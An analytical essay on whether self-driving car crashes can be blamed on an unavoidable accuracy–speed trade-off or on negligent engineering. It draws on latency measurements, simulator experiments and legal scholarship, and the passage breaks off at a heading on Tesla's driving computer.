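# Attributing autonomous vehicle crashes: unavoidable trade-off error or negligent engineering

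## The accuracy–speed trade-off and the excuse it can offer

A self-driving car is controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is on. An ADS has to act on incomplete information. If it braked for every odd reading, it would stop in traffic for steam and plastic bags, but if it waited until it was certain, it would sometimes hit a person before identifying them. Engineers therefore choose a point between these extremes, and some errors remain wherever they set it.

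Some crashes may result from the trade-off between accuracy and speed. Others result from an engineering fault, meaning a bug, omission or design flaw that the maker could remove without giving up either. To a bystander, the two kinds of crash look the same because in both the car hits something it should have avoided.

The difference between an unavoidable error and a bug matters to whoever has to answer for the crash. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. A design defect is a flaw in the design of a whole product line, rather than in the manufacture of one unit. A maker that can present a bug as the unavoidable result of deciding quickly can start to build a defense against both charges, whether or not its claim is true.

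### From sensor to brake

When a person steps off the kerb at night, the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) each detect something at different times, and the software aligns their readings by time. It then searches the combined data for objects and classifies them as pedestrians, cyclists, cars, debris and so on. Next it links each object to earlier readings and calculates its speed and direction from the successive positions. It uses the label and the motion to predict the object's path for the next few seconds. The label matters because a pedestrian may turn or stop in ways that a parked car won't.

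Planning software checks the predicted path against the car's own and picks a manoeuvre. Control software turns the manoeuvre into commands, the brakes build up pressure, and the car begins to slow. This cycle usually repeats many times a second. In some newer designs a single neural network does most of this at once, but it still has to receive sensor data before it can issue a braking command.

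Latency is the time between an event in front of the sensors and the car's response to it. Most published figures cover only part of that time. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of whether remote computers could do the driving, allots 5 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond control loop to sensing. That figure is a modelling assumption, not a measurement, and it looks low for a spinning lidar, which takes 100 milliseconds to complete one sweep at ten turns a second.

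Computing time varies far more. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), perception takes about 16 milliseconds of each cycle's 50-millisecond budget, and the fast control step takes less than half a millisecond. Bigger models can be much slower. The system in *SWIFT* (2026) takes 941.5 milliseconds to fully update its internal picture of the surroundings, so it also has a fast path that combines new camera images with the stored picture in 109.9 milliseconds.

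Measured latency also depends on where timing starts and stops. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models on a real car with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. One model, DriveVA, met the deadline when only its own running time was counted. Measured from the newest input frame to the finished plan, including the steps that feed the model and publish its result, the median over 622 plans was 1.50 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in that time. Another model in the trials uses two input frames, and its 95th-percentile delay was 2.01 seconds when measured from the older frame. A maker could therefore quote quite different latencies for the same car without saying anything false. All of these measurements end at the finished plan, so they exclude the time the car then takes to brake.

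Machines are not necessarily slow by human standards. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) measured an end-to-end latency of 277 milliseconds on an autonomous racing car and cites 600 to 700 milliseconds as typical for human drivers. It warns that the comparison is rough, partly because human drivers anticipate.

Computing is only part of the delay, though. An ADS also waits for more evidence. One blurred frame may not be enough to tell whether a shape is a person or a signpost, but ten frames might be. Even with a faster chip, designers still have to choose how many sightings the software requires before it treats an object as real.

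### A sky full of birds

The accuracy–speed trade-off is the choice between deciding sooner on poorer information and later on better information. The usual picture of it comes from a 1985 paper about computer networks, *Distributed Snapshots*, in which Chandy and Lamport asked how several computers with no common clock could record the state of their whole system. They compared the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. No single photograph can take in the whole scene, so several photographers have to piece theirs together, but they cannot take them at exactly the same instant or make the birds hold still.

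Chandy and Lamport were concerned with whether the composite would be "meaningful". In their example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If the sender is recorded just before the token leaves and the channel just after, the composite counts the token twice and shows a state the system could never have been in.

Their use of the image does not involve speed. Cooper and Levy (2022) add time pressure to it in *Fast or Accurate?*, a law journal article. Given enough time, the photographers can match up their pictures and count every bird once, but if they have to hurry, they count some birds more than once. A car's sensors have the same problem. One camera has the pedestrian in view while another does not yet, and reconciling them takes time in which the car keeps moving.

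How much time a system should allow for accuracy depends on its job. Cooper and Levy compare social media sites, which show comments quickly even if some appear out of order, with cash machines, which make customers wait so that the balance is right. For a car, the answer varies with the conditions. On an empty country road with a possible pedestrian far ahead, it may be safer to take longer and be sure. On a crowded street, half a second of extra checking could kill someone. Cooper and Levy therefore treat the trade-off as a dial that may need a different position for each operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a maker intends its ADS to drive). The position engineers choose is the trade-off setting, and they can choose it well or badly.

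### Agreement and correctness

Cooper and Levy explain in a footnote that they use "accuracy" for what specialists in distributed systems call consistency, meaning whether the sensors or computers agree with one another. Most people who build vision systems use the word for whether the model is right about what is out there. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) belongs to this second tradition, and its tests set a model's execution time against how well the car drives.

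*Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (Cooper, Levy and De Sa, 2021) distinguishes two forms of the trade-off. One is between how correct a machine-learning model is and how long it takes to run. The other is between how closely separate computers agree and how long they take to share their data. A self-driving car has both at once, and both fit the broad definition of the trade-off as a choice between poorer information now and better information later.

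A car's sensors can agree and still be wrong in a crash. For example, they might all classify a person in dark clothing as a shadow within a few milliseconds. In another crash, the camera data might indicate a person while the radar data indicate nothing. An investigator who looked only at how long the sensors disagreed would find the second problem and miss the first.

The distinction also affects how inevitable the error is. The classic theory concerns computers that hold separate data and need time to pass it around. Data travels only a short distance inside one car, so when camera and radar conflict, the reason is more likely that they are good at detecting different things than that one holds an out-of-date copy. Calling the error behind a single-car crash "inherent", a term borrowed from distributed systems, is therefore probably a weaker excuse for the manufacturer than it seems. The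 term would apply more directly to cars that share data with each other and with traffic lights, which Cooper and Levy also discuss.

### How the excuse works

Cooper and Levy start from the premise that a car that must act within fractions of a second will nearly always act before its parts fully agree, so some inaccuracy is always present. After a crash, the maker can point to this inaccuracy, and nobody can deny that it was there. If outsiders cannot work out what it contributed, the maker can blame it for whatever really went wrong, including a bug that came from negligent engineering. The inaccuracy then becomes, in the article's words, an "overarching, nebulous source of crash-inducing error".

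The accuracy–speed trade-off is a weak excuse for a crash because it fits every case. Every trip involves decisions on incomplete information, including trips that end safely. Suppose tests show that a detector misses one pedestrian in ten thousand. Any single miss is then consistent with the expected rate, whether it came from bad light or from code that discarded the reading. To explain a particular crash, the maker would have to say what information was missing at the moment of decision and why a well-built system could not have had it in time.

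A real trade-off between accuracy and speed does not make the manufacturer's chosen balance a good one. Cooper and colleagues make this point about the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. In their view, the car achieved neither accuracy nor speed, which is a sign of poor implementation rather than a reasoned choice. A manufacturer can be to blame for the balance it chose even if the code did exactly what the engineers intended.

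The pattern is older than self-driving cars. *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, a 1996 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, called it scapegoating the computer. Nissenbaum observed that once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underrate the part that humans played. A program cannot be held responsible for harm, though blaming it sounds reasonable because it is often the immediate cause. Nissenbaum likened blaming a program to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The essay treated "bugs" as a separate barrier to accountability, because people in computing had come to speak of them as unavoidable natural hazards.

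The trade-off excuse combines those two moves, and it is harder to dismiss than blaming bugs because it has real theory behind it. *Trust Is Not Enough*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM by one of Nissenbaum's later co-authors, describes the machine learning version, in which developers attribute errors to statistical properties that no one can change. It also grants that some of those properties are real. Where the thing to be predicted is partly random, the error rate has a floor. The excuse is awkward to deal with because it will occasionally be true.

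### Tools to check it

In 2021, Cooper and colleagues called on computer scientists to build tools for assessing a system's trade-off, and to give this the same priority as any other feature of the system. Regulators would use the tools before deployment to decide how much risk to accept, and after a crash to find out whether the car had exceeded that level. In Tempe the delay lasted several seconds, so it was clear even without detailed records that something was wrong. When events happen much faster, they argued, only detailed records could distinguish a bug from a deliberate choice. Without such tools, they expected the burden of proof to fall on victims, who can seldom afford to take a large manufacturer to court.

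Cooper and Levy applied the proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. NHTSA lets makers certify their own cars and relies mainly on recalls afterwards. A tool that showed how far the sensors disagreed, and for how long, could help it decide whether a crash was a rare case within an accepted tolerance or a sign of a systemic problem. It might also spare some injured people the cost of hiring several experts. Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), returns to these trade-offs and presents them as a useful way to explain machine-learning risks to policymakers.

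These were calls for research, and the proposal has gaps that its authors partly admit. The nearest precedent they offer is a set of tools that Facebook built to detect disagreement between its servers, and they concede that these tools would not transfer directly to cars. Recording takes computing power that the car also needs for driving, so logging is itself subject to the accuracy–speed trade-off. A measure of disagreement would also miss cases where all the sensors agreed and were wrong. Even with a perfect record, someone would have to judge whether the setting was appropriate, a word that Cooper and Levy acknowledge is open to interpretation.

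### Has any maker used it?

Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2022 article names a manufacturer that has used the trade-off as an excuse after a crash. Both discuss this only as a possibility, with wording such as "could attempt." Cooper and Levy base their prediction on manufacturers' motives and the industry's record, including Volkswagen's use of software to cheat emissions tests. That record makes the worry reasonable, but hiding a fault is different from admitting an error and calling it unavoidable.

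A closer parallel comes from outside the car industry. Northpointe, which sold a risk-scoring tool to US criminal courts, answered a charge of racial bias by saying that the tool showed no bias on a different measure of fairness. The company was using a mathematical property of its system to answer a complaint about harm.

For cars, the excuse is best treated as a prediction until someone documents a case of it. Someone might make the excuse without using the word "trade-off", for example by saying that no system can be perfect in a split second. Either version would warrant the same request to show how the lack of time affected the crash in question.

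## When the trade-off can explain a crash: reasoning from theory

Theory can narrow down what a maker would have to show before the accuracy–speed trade-off counts as an explanation for a crash, though it can't settle what happened in a particular one. Every known way of building the system on a given set of hardware can be plotted as a point on a graph, with latency on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The upper edge of these points is the best available curve, the highest accuracy anyone knows how to reach at each latency. A design on the curve can become faster only by becoming less accurate, while a design below it could improve on one measure without losing on the other.

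Researchers who compare object detectors, the programs that find people and cars in camera images, routinely draw this graph. *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026), a comparison of two detector families, calls a model Pareto-efficient if no other model is more accurate and also needs less computation. *Real-Time Traffic Density Estimation* (2026), which tested detectors for traffic monitoring, found that RT-DETR-l failed this test. It processed only 30 frames a second and was less accurate than mid-sized models that ran faster. An engineer who chose it for that job would have given up speed without gaining accuracy.

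In the same tests, the lightest models ran at more than 250 frames a second and scored about 0.48 on a standard accuracy scale that goes up to 1. The most accurate model scored 0.524 at 56 frames a second. The extra accuracy takes about 14 milliseconds more per frame, in which time a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 28 centimetres.

### Four causes

An inherent limit is the error that would remain in a system on the best available curve with a justified setting. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, and no known system that could run on the car's hardware could recognise the child in time. If the car was also driving at a sensible speed for a street with parked vans, the engineers could not have prevented the crash without making the car worse elsewhere.

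A badly chosen trade-off setting is different, because the system may be on the curve but at the wrong point. One such setting is the number of frames in which an object must be seen before the system confirms it. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022), a method for working out how quickly a car must process its camera images, adds this confirmation delay to the processing time and assumes five frames in its experiments. At 30 frames a second, five frames take a sixth of a second, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 3.3 metres. At 10 frames a second they take half a second, in which the car travels 10 metres, so a confirmation rule that is sensible on a fast computer can be reckless on a slower one.

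*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* describes an earlier system, D3, that adjusts the balance between latency and accuracy by changing its deadlines as driving conditions change. Since this kind of adjustment is possible, a manufacturer that used one setting everywhere would have to explain why.

An engineering fault leaves the system below the trade-off curve. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the delay between perception and decision on a full-size vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The delay averaged 522 milliseconds, and passing messages between programs on the same computer took 369 of them. In the planning stage, message passing took 112 of 119 milliseconds. Much of this time went to converting and copying data, which didn't make the car's view of the road more accurate.

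He and Shi wrote replacement messaging software that leaves sensor data in shared memory, where each program can read it directly. They estimate that using it throughout would cut the average by 232 milliseconds, to 290, without changing the perception or planning algorithms. That figure is partly a projection, because on the vehicle they replaced the messaging only in the module that works out the car's position. The new software also drops old frames when a program falls behind, so a little data is lost. Even so, a saving that large with the same algorithms is hard to describe as a trade-off.

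*COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) offers a way to look for this kind of waste by splitting reaction time into the wait for the next sensor frame, the computing itself, and idle time in which data sits in a queue. Computing improves accuracy, while idle time usually has no benefit. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the step that combines sensor data runs ten times a second to match the lidar, so data on an object that only a camera has detected may have to wait. Apollo's designers chose this rate because the planner downstream could not keep up with a faster stream. Liu and colleagues still cut average latency from 74 to 52 milliseconds, and the worst case from 203 to 124, with changes that included faster paths for urgent objects and better scheduling.

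That leaves earlier choices that made the limit matter: a weak computer, a high speed, or an operational design domain that was too wide. The software may have done as well as any software could in the final second, but the maker decided how much computing power it had and how fast the car was going. Hsiao and colleagues estimated that high-quality perception for 12 cameras could need more computing power than a top automotive chip of the time could supply. A company that fits only one such chip will face the trade-off sooner than a company that fits two.

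When a car responds late, a weak computer can be hard to tell from poor engineering. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) examined chips built from many small processing blocks called tiles. With an existing scheduling method, adding tiles cut the 99th-percentile latency of the driving tasks from 130 to 30 milliseconds. A better method met the deadline with 300 tiles instead of 400. If a car with 300 tiles responded late, its maker could have prevented the delay with either a bigger chip or a better scheduler.

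The trade-off excuses at most the crashes caused by the inherent limit. If the engineers chose a bad setting, the trade-off was real but they had a better option within it. If there was an engineering fault, the system could have been faster or more accurate without any loss in the other. If the computer was too weak or the car was driving too fast, the maker chose the conditions that left too little time, and has to justify that choice too. Even an inherent limit explains a crash without necessarily excusing it, since someone could still argue that a car with that much error left in it did not belong on the road.

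### What a tenth of a second changes

A simple calculation shows when latency matters. A car moving at speed v travels v times its latency before it starts to slow, then another v²/2a while braking to a stop at deceleration a. At 20 m/s, with hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), the braking distance is 28.6 metres. The table assumes that the pedestrian stays in the car's path, that the brakes reach full force at once and that the car doesn't swerve.

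| Speed | Pedestrian visible at | Latency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 0.2 s | Stops 7.4 m short |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 0.7 s | Hits at 6 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 1.2 s | Hits at about 13 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 31 m | 0.1 s | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 20 m/s | 31 m | 0.2 s | Hits at about 4.7 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 40 m | 0.7 s | Stops 13.4 m short |

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a 40-metre gap ahead can stop in time only if its latency is at most 0.57 seconds. Hsiao and colleagues run this sort of calculation continuously for every nearby road user and reduce the available gap by a tenth for safety, which would lower the limit here to 0.37 seconds. The limit varies widely with the situation, and in simulated near-crashes Liu and colleagues estimated it at 160 to 622 milliseconds.

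A tenth of a second changes whether a car hits a pedestrian only in a narrow range of cases. At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 metres in that time, so cutting latency from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds prevents a collision only if the pedestrian first becomes visible between 32.6 and 34.6 metres away. The car would stop in time for anyone farther away even with the longer latency, and would hit anyone closer even with the shorter one. A maker who blames a crash on being a few milliseconds short should be able to show that it fell within this range, as should a victim's lawyer who blames a few wasted milliseconds in the code.

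Even when an extra tenth of a second of delay does not cause a collision, it could make the injuries much worse. With the pedestrian at 31 metres, increasing the delay from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds raises the impact speed from 4.7 to 7.1 m/s.

The relevant latency is the one at the moment of the crash, which may be far from the average. Liu and colleagues cite a commercial vehicle with an average latency of 164 milliseconds and occasional delays of 740 milliseconds. In the 40-metre example, that car would stop comfortably at its average latency but hit the pedestrian at about 7 m/s with the longer delay. Heavy traffic can cause such a delay by giving the software more to compute, but so can programs competing for the same processor. The maker should have to say which of these caused the delay.

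Speed and road conditions often matter more than the trade-off. At 15 m/s, even a latency of 0.7 seconds leaves plenty of room to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), which treats the time perception takes as the car's reaction time, notes that weather also changes the stopping distance by affecting tyre grip. If a wet road cut the deceleration in the example to 4 m/s², the car would need 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Even with no latency, it would hit a pedestrian 40 metres ahead because it was going too fast for how far it could see, so the trade-off could not have made the collision unavoidable.

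### Missed hazards and false alarms

Engineers also have to balance missed hazards against false alarms, and people easily confuse this with the trade-off between accuracy and speed. Engineers set a threshold for how much evidence the car needs before it brakes. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and takes no extra time, whereas waiting for more evidence can reduce both.

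Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in 80% of frames that contain one and 10% of frames that don't. If the car waits for three frames and brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian in at least two, instead of acting on a single frame, its miss rate falls from 20% to about 10% and its false alarm rate from 10% to about 3%. At ten frames a second, waiting for the two extra frames delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. These figures assume that errors in successive frames are independent. In practice, whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame, such as dark clothing, often hides them in the next, so waiting helps less.

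Psychologists distinguish between a shift in bias towards one answer and a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, participants who became more cautious about reporting a target had fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. Psychologists usually explain speed with the diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* explains that a higher boundary makes decisions slower but more accurate. *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time* describes both adjustments in the same model, where the distance between the boundaries sets the trade-off between speed and accuracy and the starting point sets any bias.

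*When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* notes that the diffusion model is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test. After each reading, the test computes how many times more likely the evidence so far would be if a pedestrian were there than if the road were clear. By the standard approximation, a system that accepts a 10% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate brakes once that ratio reaches (1 − 0.2)/0.1, or 8, and dismisses the object once it falls to 0.2/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.22. Lowering both error rates to 1% moves the thresholds to 99 and 1/99, which take more readings to reach. For given error rates, no other test needs fewer readings on average, at least when the readings are independent and come from the same distribution.

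After a crash, investigators can ask whether another half second would have changed the car's decision. If the car had a person in view for four seconds and the evidence never reached the threshold for braking, lack of time does not explain the crash. The maker may have had a reasonable case for a high threshold, since unnecessary sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. But it should then defend the threshold as a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, with figures for how many false alarms it prevented and how many real hazards it missed. This trade-off overlaps with the one between speed and accuracy when designers make the car wait to suppress false alarms, for example by requiring five frames of confirmation.

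Cooper and Levy suggest that a car can also slow down to gain time to resolve its uncertainty, rather than either braking hard or carrying on. In the example with a pedestrian at 40 metres, suppose the software still needs 0.7 seconds to be sure, but the car starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², after 0.2 seconds. When it brakes hard at 0.7 seconds, it stops about half a metre short instead of hitting the pedestrian at 6 m/s. In a false alarm, the passengers would feel a slight tug on the seat belt. A maker who says the car had to choose between speed and accuracy should explain why it couldn't brake gently first.

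### Seeing the curve from outside

One objection to this scheme is that nobody outside the company can see the best available curve. Public benchmarks help only a little, because they mostly test detectors on photographs and video rather than whole cars, and their timings are unreliable. *RF-DETR* (2025), which introduced a family of detectors, describes benchmarking in the field as inconsistent and attributes much of the variation in measured latency to graphics processors overheating or throttling their power.

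An outsider can show an engineering fault without knowing the whole curve, though, by finding one design that would have run on the same hardware, at least as accurately and noticeably faster. Some courts ask for an alternative design in much the same way. He and Shi did roughly this for Autoware, but they could inspect the software. An inherent limit is much harder to show, because it requires evidence that no better design was available. Since the maker claims the limit and knows most about its own system, it seems fair to expect the maker to produce that evidence. The objection still stands for closed systems and for small shortfalls.

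The trade-off between speed and accuracy also shifts as detectors improve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GTR*, report a detector that scores 59.4 on a standard test in 2.1 milliseconds. The largest RF-DETR model they compared it with, from a family less than a year older, scores 58.6 in 3.2 milliseconds. Without an extra round of training on a second set of images, the new detector scores only 56.2, so part of the gain comes from training data rather than a better design.

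The reply to this objection is to judge a car against the trade-off curve engineers knew when they built it. That works for hardware, which is expensive to replace, but less well for software, which a maker may be able to update every few weeks, and we can't work out from theory how soon a company should adopt a better method. I think this part of the objection stands, though it matters less than it might seem. At 20 m/s, a car travels about 2 centimetres in the 1.1 milliseconds between those two detectors. If a newer detector would have prevented a crash, the more likely reason is that it would have recognised a person the older one missed.

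### Judging a setting after the crash

After a crash, almost any setting looks wrong. Waiting for a third frame looks like a mistake if the car hit someone, but so does acting on two if the car braked for a plastic bag and a lorry ran into the back of it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this kind of judgment on 76 Stanford undergraduates. Some heard a planning hearing about whether a city should pay a bridge operator through the winter to guard against floods. Others heard the same evidence as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery. Three quarters of the students at the hearing decided that a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of those at the trial found the city negligent for having made the same decision. Another group heard the judge warn them about hindsight and tell them to consider other ways things could have turned out, but this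 made no significant difference.

This was a small study of students, but Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan also found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence, in a 2016 article summarised by Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. In a review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) consider the consequences of this bias important for both negligence and product liability. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates two effects that could hurt a manufacturer. Hindsight bias makes a crash seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless.

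The best reply to the hindsight objection is to judge a setting by all the driving it was meant for. An investigator could run the chosen setting and several alternatives over the same large set of recorded drives and count the collisions, near misses and needless stops under each. Ideally, the people choosing between them would not know which one was in the car. If the maker's setting performs well in this comparison, the crash is weak evidence against it. Without such a comparison, the objection remains unanswered, and it is probably the strongest one a maker has when the dispute is over a setting.

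The hindsight objection is much weaker against an engineering fault. Software that wastes 232 milliseconds does so on every trip, and people can see that without knowing about a crash. Hindsight still matters in judging whether a careful company would have found the fault in time, because bugs also look easier to spot once someone has pointed them out.

### More than one cause

Crashes also don't fit neatly into the four categories. In the earlier example, a car takes 0.7 seconds to respond and hits a pedestrian at 6 m/s. Suppose that delay includes 0.23 seconds of avoidable message copying and a five-frame confirmation rule running at 30 frames a second. Correcting the fault, changing the setting or lowering the speed would each have prevented the crash. The car stops in time without the copying, stops with about 10 centimetres to spare if it acts on one frame instead of five, and stops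 easily if it was travelling at 15 m/s. The maker could truthfully say that the car hit the pedestrian because it was taking time to be accurate, without mentioning the copying or the speed.

I don't think this objection can be answered if the aim is to give each crash a single cause. The four categories still work for sorting causes, and an investigator can ask what would have happened without each one. A fault still counts even if an inherent limit also contributed to the crash. Sometimes removing the fault would not have prevented the collision. With a latency of 1.2 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 13 m/s, and cutting 0.3 seconds of waste only lowers that to 9.6 m/s. But the energy of the impact falls by almost half, which could mean the pedestrian suffers a broken leg instead of dying.

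A fixable delay can also make a detection failure look like an inherent limit. If messages take up 232 milliseconds, engineers have less time left for checking, and they may sensibly settle for fewer frames or a cruder detector. When the car later fails to detect someone, that setting will look justified. The failure reflects an inherent limit only if the car would still have missed that person with the messaging fixed and the saved time spent on checking.

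## Experiments that measure how delay affects driving

Researchers can add delay to a driving system, change as little else as possible, and measure how much worse it drives. This shows more than calculating stopping distances would, because delay affects steering and prediction as well as braking.

### Scoring a detector when its answer arrives

Most tests of object detectors don't count how long the detector takes. The tester compares its answer with what was in the image it was given. On a moving car, the pedestrian is somewhere else by the time the answer is ready. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced streaming evaluation, which accounts for this delay, for detectors that draw boxes on camera images. At each moment, the tester compares the detector's latest finished output with where everything is right then. A slow detector loses points even if it was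 right about the image it was given, so a single score covers both accuracy and latency.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, built a test of this kind for detectors that estimate positions in three dimensions. They point out that the age of the car's information can reach twice the detector's running time. If a detector takes 200 milliseconds per image, its result for the first image arrives at 200 milliseconds and remains the newest available until the next arrives at 400. Just before then, a car moving at 20 m/s has travelled almost 8 metres since the camera took the first image.

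The choice of computer can affect the score more than the choice of detector. On a fast desktop graphics card, the detector BEVFormer scored 0.310 in this test and its rival BEVDet scored 0.289. On an older card, BEVFormer processed only one image every three seconds and its score fell to 0.074, while BEVDet still scored 0.254. An engineer who chose BEVFormer for its accuracy and then fitted a cheap, slow computer would have given the car much worse detection than BEVDet would have provided.

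Software can recover some of the performance lost to delay. Peng and colleagues designed a detector that also predicts where each object is heading and uses the prediction to correct for the delay. On a small computer built for robots and vehicles, it kept about 80% of the score it gets when delay is ignored. The correction should work best for objects that move steadily and worst for those that suddenly change direction, as a child might. If a car hit a cyclist riding at constant speed because it had braked for the cyclist's earlier position, the maker would struggle to blame an inherent limit.

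### Adding delay in a simulator

Streaming evaluation uses recorded drives, so the detector's output can't affect what happens next. To find out whether delay causes crashes, researchers need a simulator in which the car responds to driving commands. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, published in May 2026, used the open-source simulator CARLA. A single neural network received the image from one camera and the car's speed, and produced steering, throttle and brake commands. It drove two routes in each of two towns, on empty roads, in light traffic and in heavier traffic, for a total of 12 runs per configuration. To imitate a slower computer, the simulator kept applying the previous command for a set time before the new one took effect.

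With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed 92 to 100% of its routes, depending on the configuration, and had collisions in 0 to 25% of runs. At 200 milliseconds, it completed 0 to 8% and had collisions in 83 to 100%. The study describes a cliff at about 150 milliseconds, where collisions rise sharply and completion drops. Its detailed figures suggest that, as the delay grows, collisions rise before completion drops. At 150 milliseconds, a version using full-size images still finished 11 of its 12 routes but had collisions on 7 of them.

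With only 12 runs, the 8% completion rate represents a single completed route, and zero collisions is still compatible with a true collision rate of about one in five. The change between 100 and 200 milliseconds is far too big to be chance, but the exact delay at which performance drops sharply is uncertain.

Steering is a more likely cause of the collapse than late braking, which can't account for it because an extra tenth of a second adds only 2 metres to the stopping distance even at 20 m/s. A controller that steers according to where the car was a moment ago turns too far, then corrects too late and swings back, and with enough delay the swings grow. The average number of lane crossings per route rose from about 10 at 100 milliseconds to about 66 at 150, though it varied enormously between runs. Four of the 12 runs also had no other traffic, so a configuration with collisions in at least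 10 runs must have had them in at least two runs without traffic.

This limits which crashes the cliff can explain. Delay in the steering loop is a plausible cause if a real car wove across its lane before crashing, but the CARLA result is little help to either side if the car drove straight and steadily into a pedestrian.

*SWIFT*, published in November 2026, includes a larger test in the same simulator. The car drove all 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a standard set, three times at each delay. The driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the car covered with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. A route counts as successful only if the car finishes it in time and without an offence.

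| Added delay | Driving score | Successful routes, out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 372 |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 344 |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | 110 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 6 |

The first row follows the benchmark's usual rules, under which the simulation pauses while the software computes. SWIFT needs about 110 milliseconds per decision, so the second row is a fairer guide to how it would drive. The usual rules help slower systems much more. UniDrive-WM, one of the systems in the comparison, takes 2.5 seconds per decision and has a published score of 79.3. A maker that cited a score like that after a crash would be citing a test that excluded the delay from its car's computing time.

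### Why the thresholds differ

At 500 milliseconds, SWIFT still succeeded on one route in six, whereas the single-camera network at 200 milliseconds finished at most one in 12. *SWIFT* concludes that driving requires a latency of about 100 milliseconds, but it tested no delays between 100 and 500 milliseconds. The system's performance may drop sharply somewhere in that range, or it may decline gradually.

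The two systems should also tolerate different amounts of delay. SWIFT uses six cameras and several seconds of history to plan a path four seconds ahead, while the other network reacts to one image at a time. SWIFT normally makes ten decisions a second and the other makes 20, so a 200-millisecond delay is a bigger departure from the single-camera network's normal timing. Bench2Drive's routes are also shorter, and each contains one difficult situation, which gives a weaving car less time to leave the road.

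Both experiments changed more than the delay. At delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the single-camera network also made decisions less often than usual. SWIFT kept its normal rate at 100 milliseconds, but it chose a command only twice a second at 500 milliseconds and once a second at 1,000, where each command was applied a second late. Neither study retrained its network for the delay, although Peng and colleagues found that detectors lose accuracy when images merely arrive at intervals they weren't trained on.

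The way the researchers added delay probably matters most. In both studies the car held its last throttle, brake and steering commands until new ones took effect. A car entering a bend therefore kept its wheel at the same angle for up to a second, which can send it off the road however good its sensors are. Many driving systems instead have a fast controller that keeps following the last planned path while the software plans the next one. SWIFT's four-second path would have allowed this, but the test froze the commands. With such a controller, its score at 1,000 milliseconds would probably be much higher than 11. The results therefore measure delay combined with a crude way of coping with it, and a maker could reasonably object to having its car judged by them.

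### Getting more accuracy from the same delay

The same studies also show that designers can often avoid choosing between a short delay and accurate perception. In the multi-resolution study, shrinking the camera image to three quarters of its width and height left 56% of the pixels, which makes the network faster but traffic lights harder to detect. A car using small images at a delay of 50 milliseconds ran 42 red lights over its 12 runs. With full-size images at 100 milliseconds, it ran 14. A third version switched from small to full-size images near traffic lights. It ran 15 red lights and kept the shorter delay for most of the route. It also had no collisions, while the small-image and full-size versions had collisions in two runs and one run, respectively, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

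The simulator gave the car exact information about when it was near a traffic light. A production car could get much the same information from a map, so a maker that used small images everywhere could not blame a missed red light on the trade-off alone.

*SWIFT* gets a larger gain by rearranging the work. When the system ran every step in sequence on one processor, it took 928 milliseconds per decision and scored 93.9 on NAVSIM, a test that grades planned paths against recorded scenes. The rearranged version updates its stored picture of the surroundings on a second processor, so the fast path never waits for it. This version took 198 milliseconds per decision and scored 94.0 to 94.2. Adding a processor alone would not have been enough, because a planner that waits for each update would still have waited about 760 milliseconds. Both processors were data-centre models, and nobody has yet validated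 the system on a vehicle.

TURBO (2026) moves part of the computing to remote machines, which can run larger models than the car's own computer could finish in time. This gives the car a new trade-off curve, because the best available curve depends on the hardware, but it still undermines a general claim that a car of that generation could not have done better. The argument would not apply to a crash in a tunnel where the car had lost its connection and had only its own computer.

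### Tesla's older driving computer

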